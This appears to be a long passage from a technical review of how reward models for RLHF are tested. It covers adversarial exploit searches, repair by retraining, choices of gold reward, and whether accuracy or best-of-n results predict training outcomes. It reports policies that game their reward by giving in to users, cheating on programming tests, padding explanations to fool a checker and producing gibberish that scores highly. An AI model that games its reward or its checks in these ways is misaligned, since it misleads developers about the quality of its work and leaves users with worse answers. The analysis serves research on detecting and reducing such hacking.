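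The probability of a fault in any wording matters more than the probability of a single exploit, since any particular long answer is extremely unlikely. Pathmanathan and Huang's search is limited to five candidate tokens, but that doesn't ensure the policy is likely to produce the fault, because a response made entirely of fourth and fifth choices may be unlike anything it normally writes. For a simple fault, the tester can search a large pool of responses. A short program can find answers without punctuation, for example, and if there are none in a pool the size of Coste and colleagues', with 12.6 million responses, the policy probably writes them less than once in four million tries.

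A more direct test is whether the exploit appears in a solo run. Bukharin and colleagues ran a similar test by training policies against the same reward models for three times the length that gave the best results. In the experiment with a known gold reward, only 1.3% of the resulting responses met the strict standard for an attack, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. For the three large reward models, human judges confirmed between 18% and 24% of these attacks.

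So the objection holds for most of what Adv-RM found, at least in runs of 150 to 240 steps, but not for the faults that Beigi and colleagues studied, which ordinary PPO reached on its own. The gibberish is the least likely to appear in training, but a solo run against those reward models without the substitution table would test this better than the calculation above.

A policy may reach errors far from its usual outputs if it is trained with a weaker KL penalty, trained for longer, or able to reason about its grader. The objection that a policy won't reach such errors also doesn't apply when a reward model ranks text from outside sources, because people who want a high ranking can search for exploits themselves.

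### Do repaired reward models hold up better?

If the errors found by the search matter, a reward model retrained to avoid them should do better in later training. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by adding about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons and training a new reward model from scratch. In each pair, a response produced by the attack was marked as worse than an ordinary response. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

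Policies then kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a known gold reward, the best result improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that gold reward fell less afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so this test would not have shown most of the benefit. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

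These examples helped, which is surprising because ordinary training rarely produced them. Adding them may lower the reward model's scores for odd text in general, including milder forms that policies do produce. Some of the benefit may also come from adding almost any kind of bad example. A method that needs less compute, adding responses from unrelated prompts, was competitive with Adv-RM in the same tests, though training with it was less stable.

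Beigi and colleagues compared reward models repaired with Adv-RM and with the Hacker's responses. These are their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Gives in to users | Average length (tokens) | Cheats on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 142 | 4% |
| RLHF, original reward model | 68% | 341 | 57% |
| RLHF, repaired with Adv-RM | 48% | 198 | 36% |
| RLHF, repaired with the Hacker's responses | 43% | 184 | 32% |

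Both repairs helped considerably, and the one using the Hacker's responses helped more. This fits the idea that the errors a policy can reach matter most, since the KL penalty kept the Hacker near normal language. It also fits Beigi and colleagues' explanation that Adv-RM misses exploits that both of its reward models overrate because they were trained on the same data. But the comparison favours the Hacker, whose training covered the same faults that the researchers then measured. Its repair also reduced helpfulness more, from 79 to 70, compared with 73 for Adv-RM. Neither repair came close to removing the cheating.

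Tamber and colleagues trained their reward models on several kinds of attack at once, then used them to train 8-billion-parameter policies. A language model compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. In one pairing, it rated the answer from the policy trained with the more robust reward model as better 46% of the time and the other policy's answer as better 39% of the time. The rest were ties. The advantage was small but statistically significant at both KL penalties they tried. The policies trained with the more robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the reference policy. This is evidence that robustness against artificial edits carries over to training, although the experiment didn't show how long gold reward would keep rising.

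The retraining method can affect how much accuracy a reward model loses on ordinary comparisons. Pathmanathan and Huang created new training pairs by varying the 5% of existing pairs on which their reward model was most confident. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0% when they trained from scratch on the old and new pairs together, and to 51.5%, barely better than guessing, when they trained the existing model further on only the new pairs.

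A repair may also protect a reward model only against the attack it was designed to stop. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, training on gradient-guided word swaps, which use the reward model's parameters to choose each edit, cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time. Even the combined training, which cut the success rate of typing errors from 93% to 63%, left the rate for the language model's swaps at 97%. A tester should therefore check a repaired reward model with a kind of search that was not used in the repair.

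## What can stand in for the true reward during the test?

Solo tests measure a reward model's errors against a gold reward, which has errors of its own. If the reward model shares those errors, the test can't detect them. Random errors in the gold reward do less harm to a solo test, but they can make several reward models appear to share a weakness when they don't.

### When the gold reward has the same bias

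Take the made-up reward model from earlier, which awards a point for every extra hundred words although answers stop improving at 200. Suppose the tester uses a larger model as the gold reward, and this model also overrates length, only less. If it shares a fraction s of the proxy's error, then

gold reward = true quality + s · (proxy reward − true quality)

| Typical answer | Proxy reward | True quality | Gold reward, s = 0.5 | Gold reward, s = 0.8 |
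|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words (reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 300 words | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 400 words | 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 2.1 |

With s = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 300 words, where the answers are no better than the reference policy's. With s = 0.8, the gold reward never peaks, and the measured gap at 400 words is 0.9 points instead of 4.5, so a weak reward model looks safe.

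The same test can also rank a worse reward model above a better one. A reward model that scored length correctly would lead the policy to 200-word answers, which the more biased gold model scores at 0.9. The reward model that overrates length leads the policy to 400-word answers, which the same gold model scores at 2.1.

The covariance formula for tilting shows when this happens. As optimization gets stronger, the measured gold reward changes at the rate

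Cov(proxy reward, true quality) + Cov(proxy reward, error of the gold reward)

True quality peaks when the first term reaches zero. If the gold reward's error tends to be higher on responses with high proxy reward, the second term is still positive at that point, so the measured curve keeps rising. A gold reward's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether its errors resemble those of the reward model being tested.

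### Larger reward models

The cheapest arrangement is the one Gao and colleagues used, in which one large reward model both labels the training data and provides the gold reward. Each label or score then costs one run of that model. But this design leaves out part of the error of a real reward model:

proxy reward − what people want = (proxy reward − gold reward) + (gold reward − what people want)

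The experiment measures the first difference and treats the second as zero, because it defines the gold model's score as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who gave the feedback couldn't tell that it wasn't, so their labels rewarded the trick. A gold model trained on such labels would reward it too, and the test would count a policy that used it as a success.

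Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model as the gold model and Qwen models as the proxies. Because the gold model comes from a different family, it is less likely to share the proxies' quirks from pretraining, but its labels still count as the truth.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of stand-in. Its reward models compare two stories and write a verdict. The stand-in is a gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. The gold model also labelled the data for the smaller reward models, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family.

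Policies trained with reward models that answered directly got higher gold scores than those trained with reward models that reasoned first, in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained by models like itself. A larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of outputs from two of the settings and showed no clear preference, choosing the policies trained with direct answers 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Readers would notice this after a few stories, but the gold score didn't reveal it.

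Another option is to train a larger reward model on the same human comparisons as the one under test. This takes one large training run and no new labels. The larger model's scores are no longer correct by definition, and it may not be much more accurate than the models it checks. The gold model of Eisenstein and colleagues was 79.5% accurate on summarization, against 71.4% for their largest proxies. On dialogue the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%.

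Any habits the annotators have are in the training data of both the proxy and the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues warned that the two models' errors might be correlated, and a judge that hadn't been trained on those comparisons did reveal more reward hacking. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers split the comparisons in two and trained the proxy and the gold model on separate halves. This keeps the models from learning the same mislabelled pairs, but they can still learn the same annotator habits. Splitting the comparisons also doesn't remove errors the models share because of pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, reward models from the same pretraining run gave higher ratings to the responses that the others scored highest than reward models from other runs did.

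### Prompted judges

A general-purpose language model can judge responses without any training on preference data, but it costs more per answer. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 16 verdicts for each prompt, eight for each order of the two responses, and because of the cost they did this only for their largest reward models.

Judges also give coarse scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100 and compared the results with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied. Picking the response with the highest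 judge score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick.

The judge can be less accurate in a solo test, because its scores are averaged over many prompts and the proxy selects the responses. Its weak scores still make a decline in quality harder to detect. Among responses to the same prompt, the judge's score rose by only 0.18 points on average for each one-point rise in the reference score. If that held for optimized responses, a one-point fall in quality would lower the judge's score by only 0.18 points. At a correlation of 0.27, detecting a given fall would take about 14 times as many responses as with a perfect gold reward (1/0.27²).

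Asking the judge to compare two responses directly works much better. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The second result is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response. In a solo test, the judge can compare each optimized response with one from the reference policy, which gives a win rate instead of an average score.

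Comparing responses in pairs doesn't remove bias, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of answers designed to differ in one feature. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

### People

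Human ratings come closest to what the developer wants to know, but they are expensive. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a human survey to check that a preference for biased responses wasn't a quirk of its language-model judge. Twenty paid participants each chose the best and worst of four responses to 50 prompts, so the survey covered 1,000 prompts with one opinion on each. The solo run described earlier, with three seeds and 12 checkpoints, produces 18,000 answers to score. At 200 answers per participant, scoring them would take 90 people for one reward model.

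Precise estimates also require many human comparisons. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point after 2,500 comparisons, so people can confirm a large fall in quality with far fewer comparisons than they need to locate a flat peak.

Human raters also have some of the same biases that reward models learn from them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators systematically reward answers that agree with the user's beliefs. It also cites an experiment in which a language model following a rule to prefer longer answers reproduced 57–58% of the human choices in two public datasets. That alone doesn't prove a bias, since longer answers are sometimes better. But if hurried raters use length as a shortcut, hiring more of them won't help. Raters with more time, relevant expertise and a way to check facts would provide a better gold reward, but they would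 cost more per answer.

### Exact checkers

For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run a set of tests. Each check takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on style, so a reward model's bias toward long or flattering answers can't carry over into the gold reward. But the program measures only what it was written to check, so the gold reward won't fall if a policy's explanations become unreadable while its final answers stay correct.

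Many checkers are also less accurate than they seem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, accept an incorrect solution. Better tests are hard to generate automatically. The audit cites a study in which only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct solutions and rejected the incorrect ones.

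*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics also often reject correct answers, especially from stronger policies. In a solo test, gold reward could therefore fall even if the answers are as good as before. A tester who uses a rule-based checker should read a sample of the rejected answers before concluding that quality has fallen. The paper also found that checkers based on language models were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier for a policy to exploit.

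### A task with a known true reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. A language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can compute the policy's decision on every one and then list every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were removed from the set.

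The true reward compares these reasons with the features the explanation cites:

reward = 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision

P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. R is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against flawed versions of this reward. One of these, the sufficiency checker, checked only whether the cited features settle the decision. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. The sufficiency checker scores that explanation as perfect, but its true reward before penalties is about 0.55, since P is 3/8 and R is 1.

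On 96 held-out cases, the sufficiency checker's score ended at 0.940, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The table shows the results for several checkers, with two figures where the researchers ran two seeds. Selection error, measured on explanations with known flaws, is the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
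|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only (R without P) | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Is the decision correct? | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Exact reward, each feature misread 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact reward, features extracted by a language model | 9.0% | 0.865 |

The policy exploited both checkers that ignored padding, citing more features under each. The checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks from the start, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

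A poor gold reward would have hidden the damage seen in these results. If the researchers had tested the sufficiency checker with recall as the gold reward, both would have given the padded explanation a perfect score, because its recall is 1. Checking only the decision would probably have missed the damage too.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, policies trained on sufficiency again ended with less true reward than policies trained on the exact reward in all ten runs. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The loss of true reward was smaller than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

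For open-ended tasks, this is good evidence that a policy can learn to exploit something a checker ignores while the checker's score rises. It is weak evidence of how often that happens or how much quality is lost. The true reward is known here only because the researchers defined a good explanation by a formula, and nobody has such a formula for a good essay or good advice. The encouraging result for the language model is also narrow, because the model only had to list the features an explanation cited, and the formula did the rest of the scoring.

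Even an exactly computed reward can fail to reveal padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their policies on real access rules, the policy that had learned to pad got the highest score, 0.779, although its precision, 0.702, was tied for the lowest. The reasons in those rules were only one or two features long, and the formula happened to favour citing nearly everything.

### Noise that looks like a shared error

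Random errors in the gold reward don't shift the overoptimization curve. The proxy selects responses without using the gold scores, so the noise averages out over many prompts and only makes the curve less precise. Random errors are a problem, however, when a tester wants to know whether several reward models make the same errors, for example when planning an ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect. Let q be the true quality of a response, and let reward model j give it the score q + eⱼ. The gold score is q + η, where the noise η has mean zero and variance t² and is independent of the reward models' errors. The tester can't observe q, so the measured error is

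(q + eⱼ) − (q + η) = eⱼ − η

The same η is in every reward model's measured error. For any two reward models j and k,

Cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + t²

The noise adds t² to every variance and every covariance, as an error shared by all the reward models would. Suppose two reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and t² is also 1. Their measured errors then have variance 2 and covariance 1, so they appear to have a correlation of 0.5 when the true correlation is zero. The noise doesn't affect the difference between the two scores, because η cancels.

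A second gold score with its own independent noise solves the problem. The tester measures one reward model's error against the first gold score and the other's against the second:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ)

Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four reward models, where the true variance of the average error was 0.625. As t² rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one gold score rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two gold scores stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

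The correction depends on the gold scores' errors being independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. If every reward model and both gold scores overrate length by the same amount, the shared error cancels out of every measurement. This makes the reward models' errors look less alike than they are, while noise makes them look more alike. Afrin and Shihab recommend using different kinds of gold scores, such as an exact checker and a judge, and warn that two models from different families don't necessarily make independent errors.

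Their own data show how badly two learned gold rewards can disagree. They had two reward models from outside the ensemble, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, score eight answers per prompt from a small policy. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On mathematics prompts with at least one correct answer, the two models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time.

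If both scores were true quality plus independent noise, their covariance would equal the variance of true quality, which can't be negative. A clearly negative correlation therefore means the assumption behind the correction fails on these prompts. Either the two models' errors are related, or the models reward different things.

The correction also needs a lot of data before it can guarantee anything. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a firm upper limit on the error variance for grade-school mathematics, using exact answers as one gold score and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate was 0.017 and the safety margin was about 0.61. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

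On open-ended prompts, plotting a separate curve for each gold reward is safer than averaging them. If one curve starts to fall while another keeps rising, people can compare a few hundred responses from the KL distances where this happens, which is much cheaper than having them rate every checkpoint.

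## Do test results predict what happens in training?

A developer can check a reward model's choices against labels on fixed pairs of responses, run a best-of-n test, or train a policy. Each check takes more compute than the one before, and the earlier ones are useful only if they predict the results of the later ones. Accuracy on well-chosen pairs predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Developers can use best-of-n results to identify reward models that are too weak to train with, but the evidence is mixed on whether those results can be used to rank the rest.

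### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Accuracy is the usual measure because, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes, it needs only preference labels, not a gold reward. But accuracy is too crude a measure, because it treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful.

Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs. Suppose one reward model misorders nine of the ten pairs among the five worst responses and gets every other pair right. Another ranks the worst response first and orders the other nine correctly, which also makes nine pairs wrong. Both models are 80% accurate, but best-of-10 picks the best response with the first model and the worst response with the second.

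Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of proxy and gold reward. For each combination they computed the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and a ratio that shows how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

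(G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

G_start is the initial policy's average gold reward. G_proxy is the average after optimizing against the proxy, and G_gold is the average after optimizing directly against the gold reward with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that optimizing against the proxy worked as well as optimizing against the gold reward, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

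| Optimization | Correlation of accuracy with the ratio | Share of variation that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 57% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.64 | 41% |

Accuracy therefore left about two fifths of the variation unexplained for best-of-n and three fifths for reinforcement learning. These reward models were also unusually alike, differing only in label noise.

Accuracy alone can't predict the effect of optimization. The accuracy of one reward model judged by another is how often the two agree, so it stays the same if they swap roles, but the effect of optimization changes. When Wen and colleagues used the model trained on clean labels as the gold reward, best-of-n caused almost no decline in gold reward. When they used the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the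 first case.

Accuracy would determine the result if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically, but it has a simple exact form:

gold gain ÷ proxy gain = cos²(π · accuracy)

The real share of the proxy gain is 35% at 70% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and 65% at 80%, so a few points of accuracy can matter a lot. Some of the measured combinations were far from this curve, which suggests that their errors weren't just independent noise. Adversarial retraining, described earlier, is another case where accuracy barely changed but policies could train for much longer.

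### Agreement across prompts

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning depend on the correlation with reference scores among responses to the same prompt. Overall correlation, another common measure, can be much higher, as it was in Landesberg's test of GPT-5, described earlier.

He repeated the comparison with five judges on about 500 prompts with four responses each. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each judge achieved:

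| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation overstated how good every judge was, but it ranked all five correctly. It is more misleading when the judges are tested on different test sets. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to Landesberg's main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers.

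The gap was largest in a pilot that closely resembled a best-of-n test, using four responses from the same policy to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. The 2% figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

The pilot's results also aren't typical of judges in general. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used two judges, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, to select answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points when the judges chose from four responses and 17.2 points when they chose from 40. However, GPT-OSS-120B graded the selected answers, and it belongs to the same model family as one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, so shared preferences may account for part of the gain.

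Landesberg also found that direct comparisons do not always have the advantage described in the previous section. When GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four responses, it achieved 12% of the possible improvement, against 26% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons, at 69% against 80%, though on only 40 prompts. Comparisons are therefore not a safe default when there are more than two responses.

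### Which pairs predict best-of-n results

How well accuracy predicts best-of-n results depends heavily on which responses are in the test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 ways of building a test from the same 500 mathematics problems, using 14 public reward models and two policies, one specialized in mathematics and one general.

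They first measured each reward model with best-of-n, using up to 1,024 responses per problem, or 5.9 nats. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to two curves. Curve f shows the gold reward when the gold reward itself selects the response, and curve g shows the gold reward when the proxy selects it. Their measure, which they call the degree of overoptimization, is the area between the curves as a share of the area under f:

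γ = ∫|f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫f(d) dd, for d = √KL from zero to the end of the test

The gold reward was either the strongest of the 14 reward models or whether the final answer was correct. A γ of 0 means the proxy selects responses as well as the gold reward does, and a γ of 1 typically means its selections are no better than a random response. For the mathematics policy, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 when the gold reward was whether the final answer was correct.

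The name is somewhat misleading, because γ measures missed improvement, which can occur even if gold reward never falls. A reward model that gave random scores would have a γ of about 1, although its gold curve would stay flat. To find where gold reward peaks, a tester still has to look at the curve.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model. A fixed test with six responses per problem takes about 3,000, so a test that predicted γ would save a lot of computing. This table shows how well six of the designs did, using r², the share of the variation in γ that the test score explains:

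| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², mathematics policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same answer, rewritten by GPT-4o | As above | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same rewritten answer | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
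| Three from random models | Three from random models, average over all nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models, every correct answer must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which predicted almost nothing. The correct solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 after GPT-4o rewrote them, so a reward model could often tell the human solutions from machine-written ones without checking the mathematics. One small reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95% on the original design but 20% after the correct solutions were rewritten. It was also the worst of the 14 models at selecting answers in the best-of-64 test.

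The three-style design follows *RM-Bench* (2024), which reports that reward models with higher scores on its test gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. Kim and colleagues found only a moderate relationship for this design. Rewriting one answer in several styles produces much less variety than collecting answers from several models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest check of how well accuracy predicts best-of-n results. Its test has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, drawn from 20 models and some human writers. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven standard benchmarks.

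Two choices probably helped make the correlation so high. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and a wide range raises a correlation. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. The test will probably be less informative for a developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong policy.

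*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines a reward model's internal representations instead of comparing scores. It tests whether these representations capture six dimensions of preference, and reports that the results correlate strongly with how well models perform after alignment training.

### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL distance very differently, so a good result with one doesn't guarantee a good result with the other. The most encouraging evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained the mathematics policy with ten of their reward models and the general policy with nine. In the scores they list for each reward model, best-of-64 and PPO accuracy have a correlation of 0.85 for both policies. The correlation is still about 0.7 without the two reward models that did worst in training.

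However, the differences between reward models were much smaller after training. For the mathematics policy, best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the reward model, but accuracy after PPO ranged only from 26% to 30%. Two of the reward models gave best-of-64 accuracies of 56% and 46%, but accuracy after PPO was 29.4% with both.

Malik and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern when they trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. The same policy had generated the responses for their best-of-16 test. Before training, it averaged 54.1 points on nine benchmarks.

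| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6–41 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different family or different prompts | 5 | 66–73 | 49–56 | 54.5–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO results in their data have a correlation of 0.85, the same as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But this depends on the three poor models, and without them the correlation is −0.54. Removing them also changes the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results from 0.72 to −0.72. Among the nine reward models in the top row, PPO results differed by little more than a point, and best-of-16 results didn't predict which would do better.

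The reward model with the highest best-of-16 score, 56.4, was among those that failed in training, where PPO raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. This reward model was initialized from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Even a best-of-n test on the right policy can therefore miss a serious problem, at least when it applies this little optimization. Best-of-16 reaches a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the original policy.

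These results may also understate the harm from overoptimization, because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline after the peak. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than using the high-scoring model itself.

The mismatch may arise partly because the two methods depend on different comparisons. Wen and colleagues varied the quality of the responses in their accuracy test. Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy at telling good responses from middling ones best predicted PPO results. PPO had moved the policy further, so it needed a reward model that could make this distinction.

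Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores for responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can't measure their spread.

Training settings can also change how well accuracy predicts the result. Wen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.48 without a KL penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.1. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes training more local and stable. But their main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61 instead of 0.48, so part of the apparent effect may be noise.

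Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only because it tracks γ closely. Designs that predicted γ better generally predicted PPO results better too, but only up to a point. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. The strict score, which requires every correct answer to beat every wrong one, worked well for best-of-n. The average over pairs worked better for PPO, perhaps because PPO learns from many responses instead of only the top one.

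The warning is sensible, since γ comes from best-of-n and a test tailored to γ may work only for best-of-n. But the evidence for an actual decline is weak, because with nine or ten reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

### Human votes on trained policies

The experiments above judged policies with benchmarks or other reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people instead. They built a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts:

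- 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, with votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models
- 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt, for measuring accuracy and best-of-n curves

Together these give 12 measures in 12 domains. To find out which measures predict real results, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different leading reward model, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few unmodified models.

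Training used DPO on responses from the initial model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses, and the policy learned to prefer the top-scoring one over another chosen at random. The policy generated no new responses for the reward model to score during training, so this method is closer to learning from best-of-16 than to PPO.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of the trained policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they focused on each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average, which makes sense if a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the right order had almost no correlation with those ratings. As in Landesberg's work, agreement on averages poorly predicted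 choices between individual responses.

Summaries of the best-of-n curve, such as its highest point and its value at n = 32, predicted the ratings less well than accuracy did. This is weak evidence against using best-of-n as the only test, because the curves measured correct answers, whereas the voters judged responses as a whole. Frick and colleagues suggest that these summaries may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

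The reward models also had less effect than one might expect. The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, which on Chatbot Arena's usual scale means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the untrained model's 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. Among these leading reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce lower-rated policies.

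### How many models the evidence covers

| Experiment | Reward models used in training | Policies | Training method | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | PPO | RewardBench prompts |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 1 | DPO | General chat, rated by people |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 1 | PPO | Nine benchmarks |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 and 9 | 2 | PPO | Mathematics |

Landesberg did not train any policies. Kim and colleagues extended their work to code and safety, but used only best-of-16 sampling and nine reward models. Their design predicted results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did in both areas, although the linear relationship for safety was not statistically significant.

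Correlations from only nine or ten reward models are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 from ten reward models is 0.47 to 0.96. For Frick and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 from nine, it is 0.22 to 0.95, and even that is too narrow because they picked the best of dozens of correlations. By comparison, the interval for Malik and colleagues' best-of-n correlation of 0.87, from 113 reward models, is 0.82 to 0.91. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent results would.

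These intervals also don't account for variation between policies, and no policy trained in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. A developer with a much larger policy can't assume the same correlations hold. The developer could train that policy briefly with two or three of the candidate reward models to check whether they rank in the same order as in the best-of-n test.

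## What happened when overoptimized reward models were put in ensembles?

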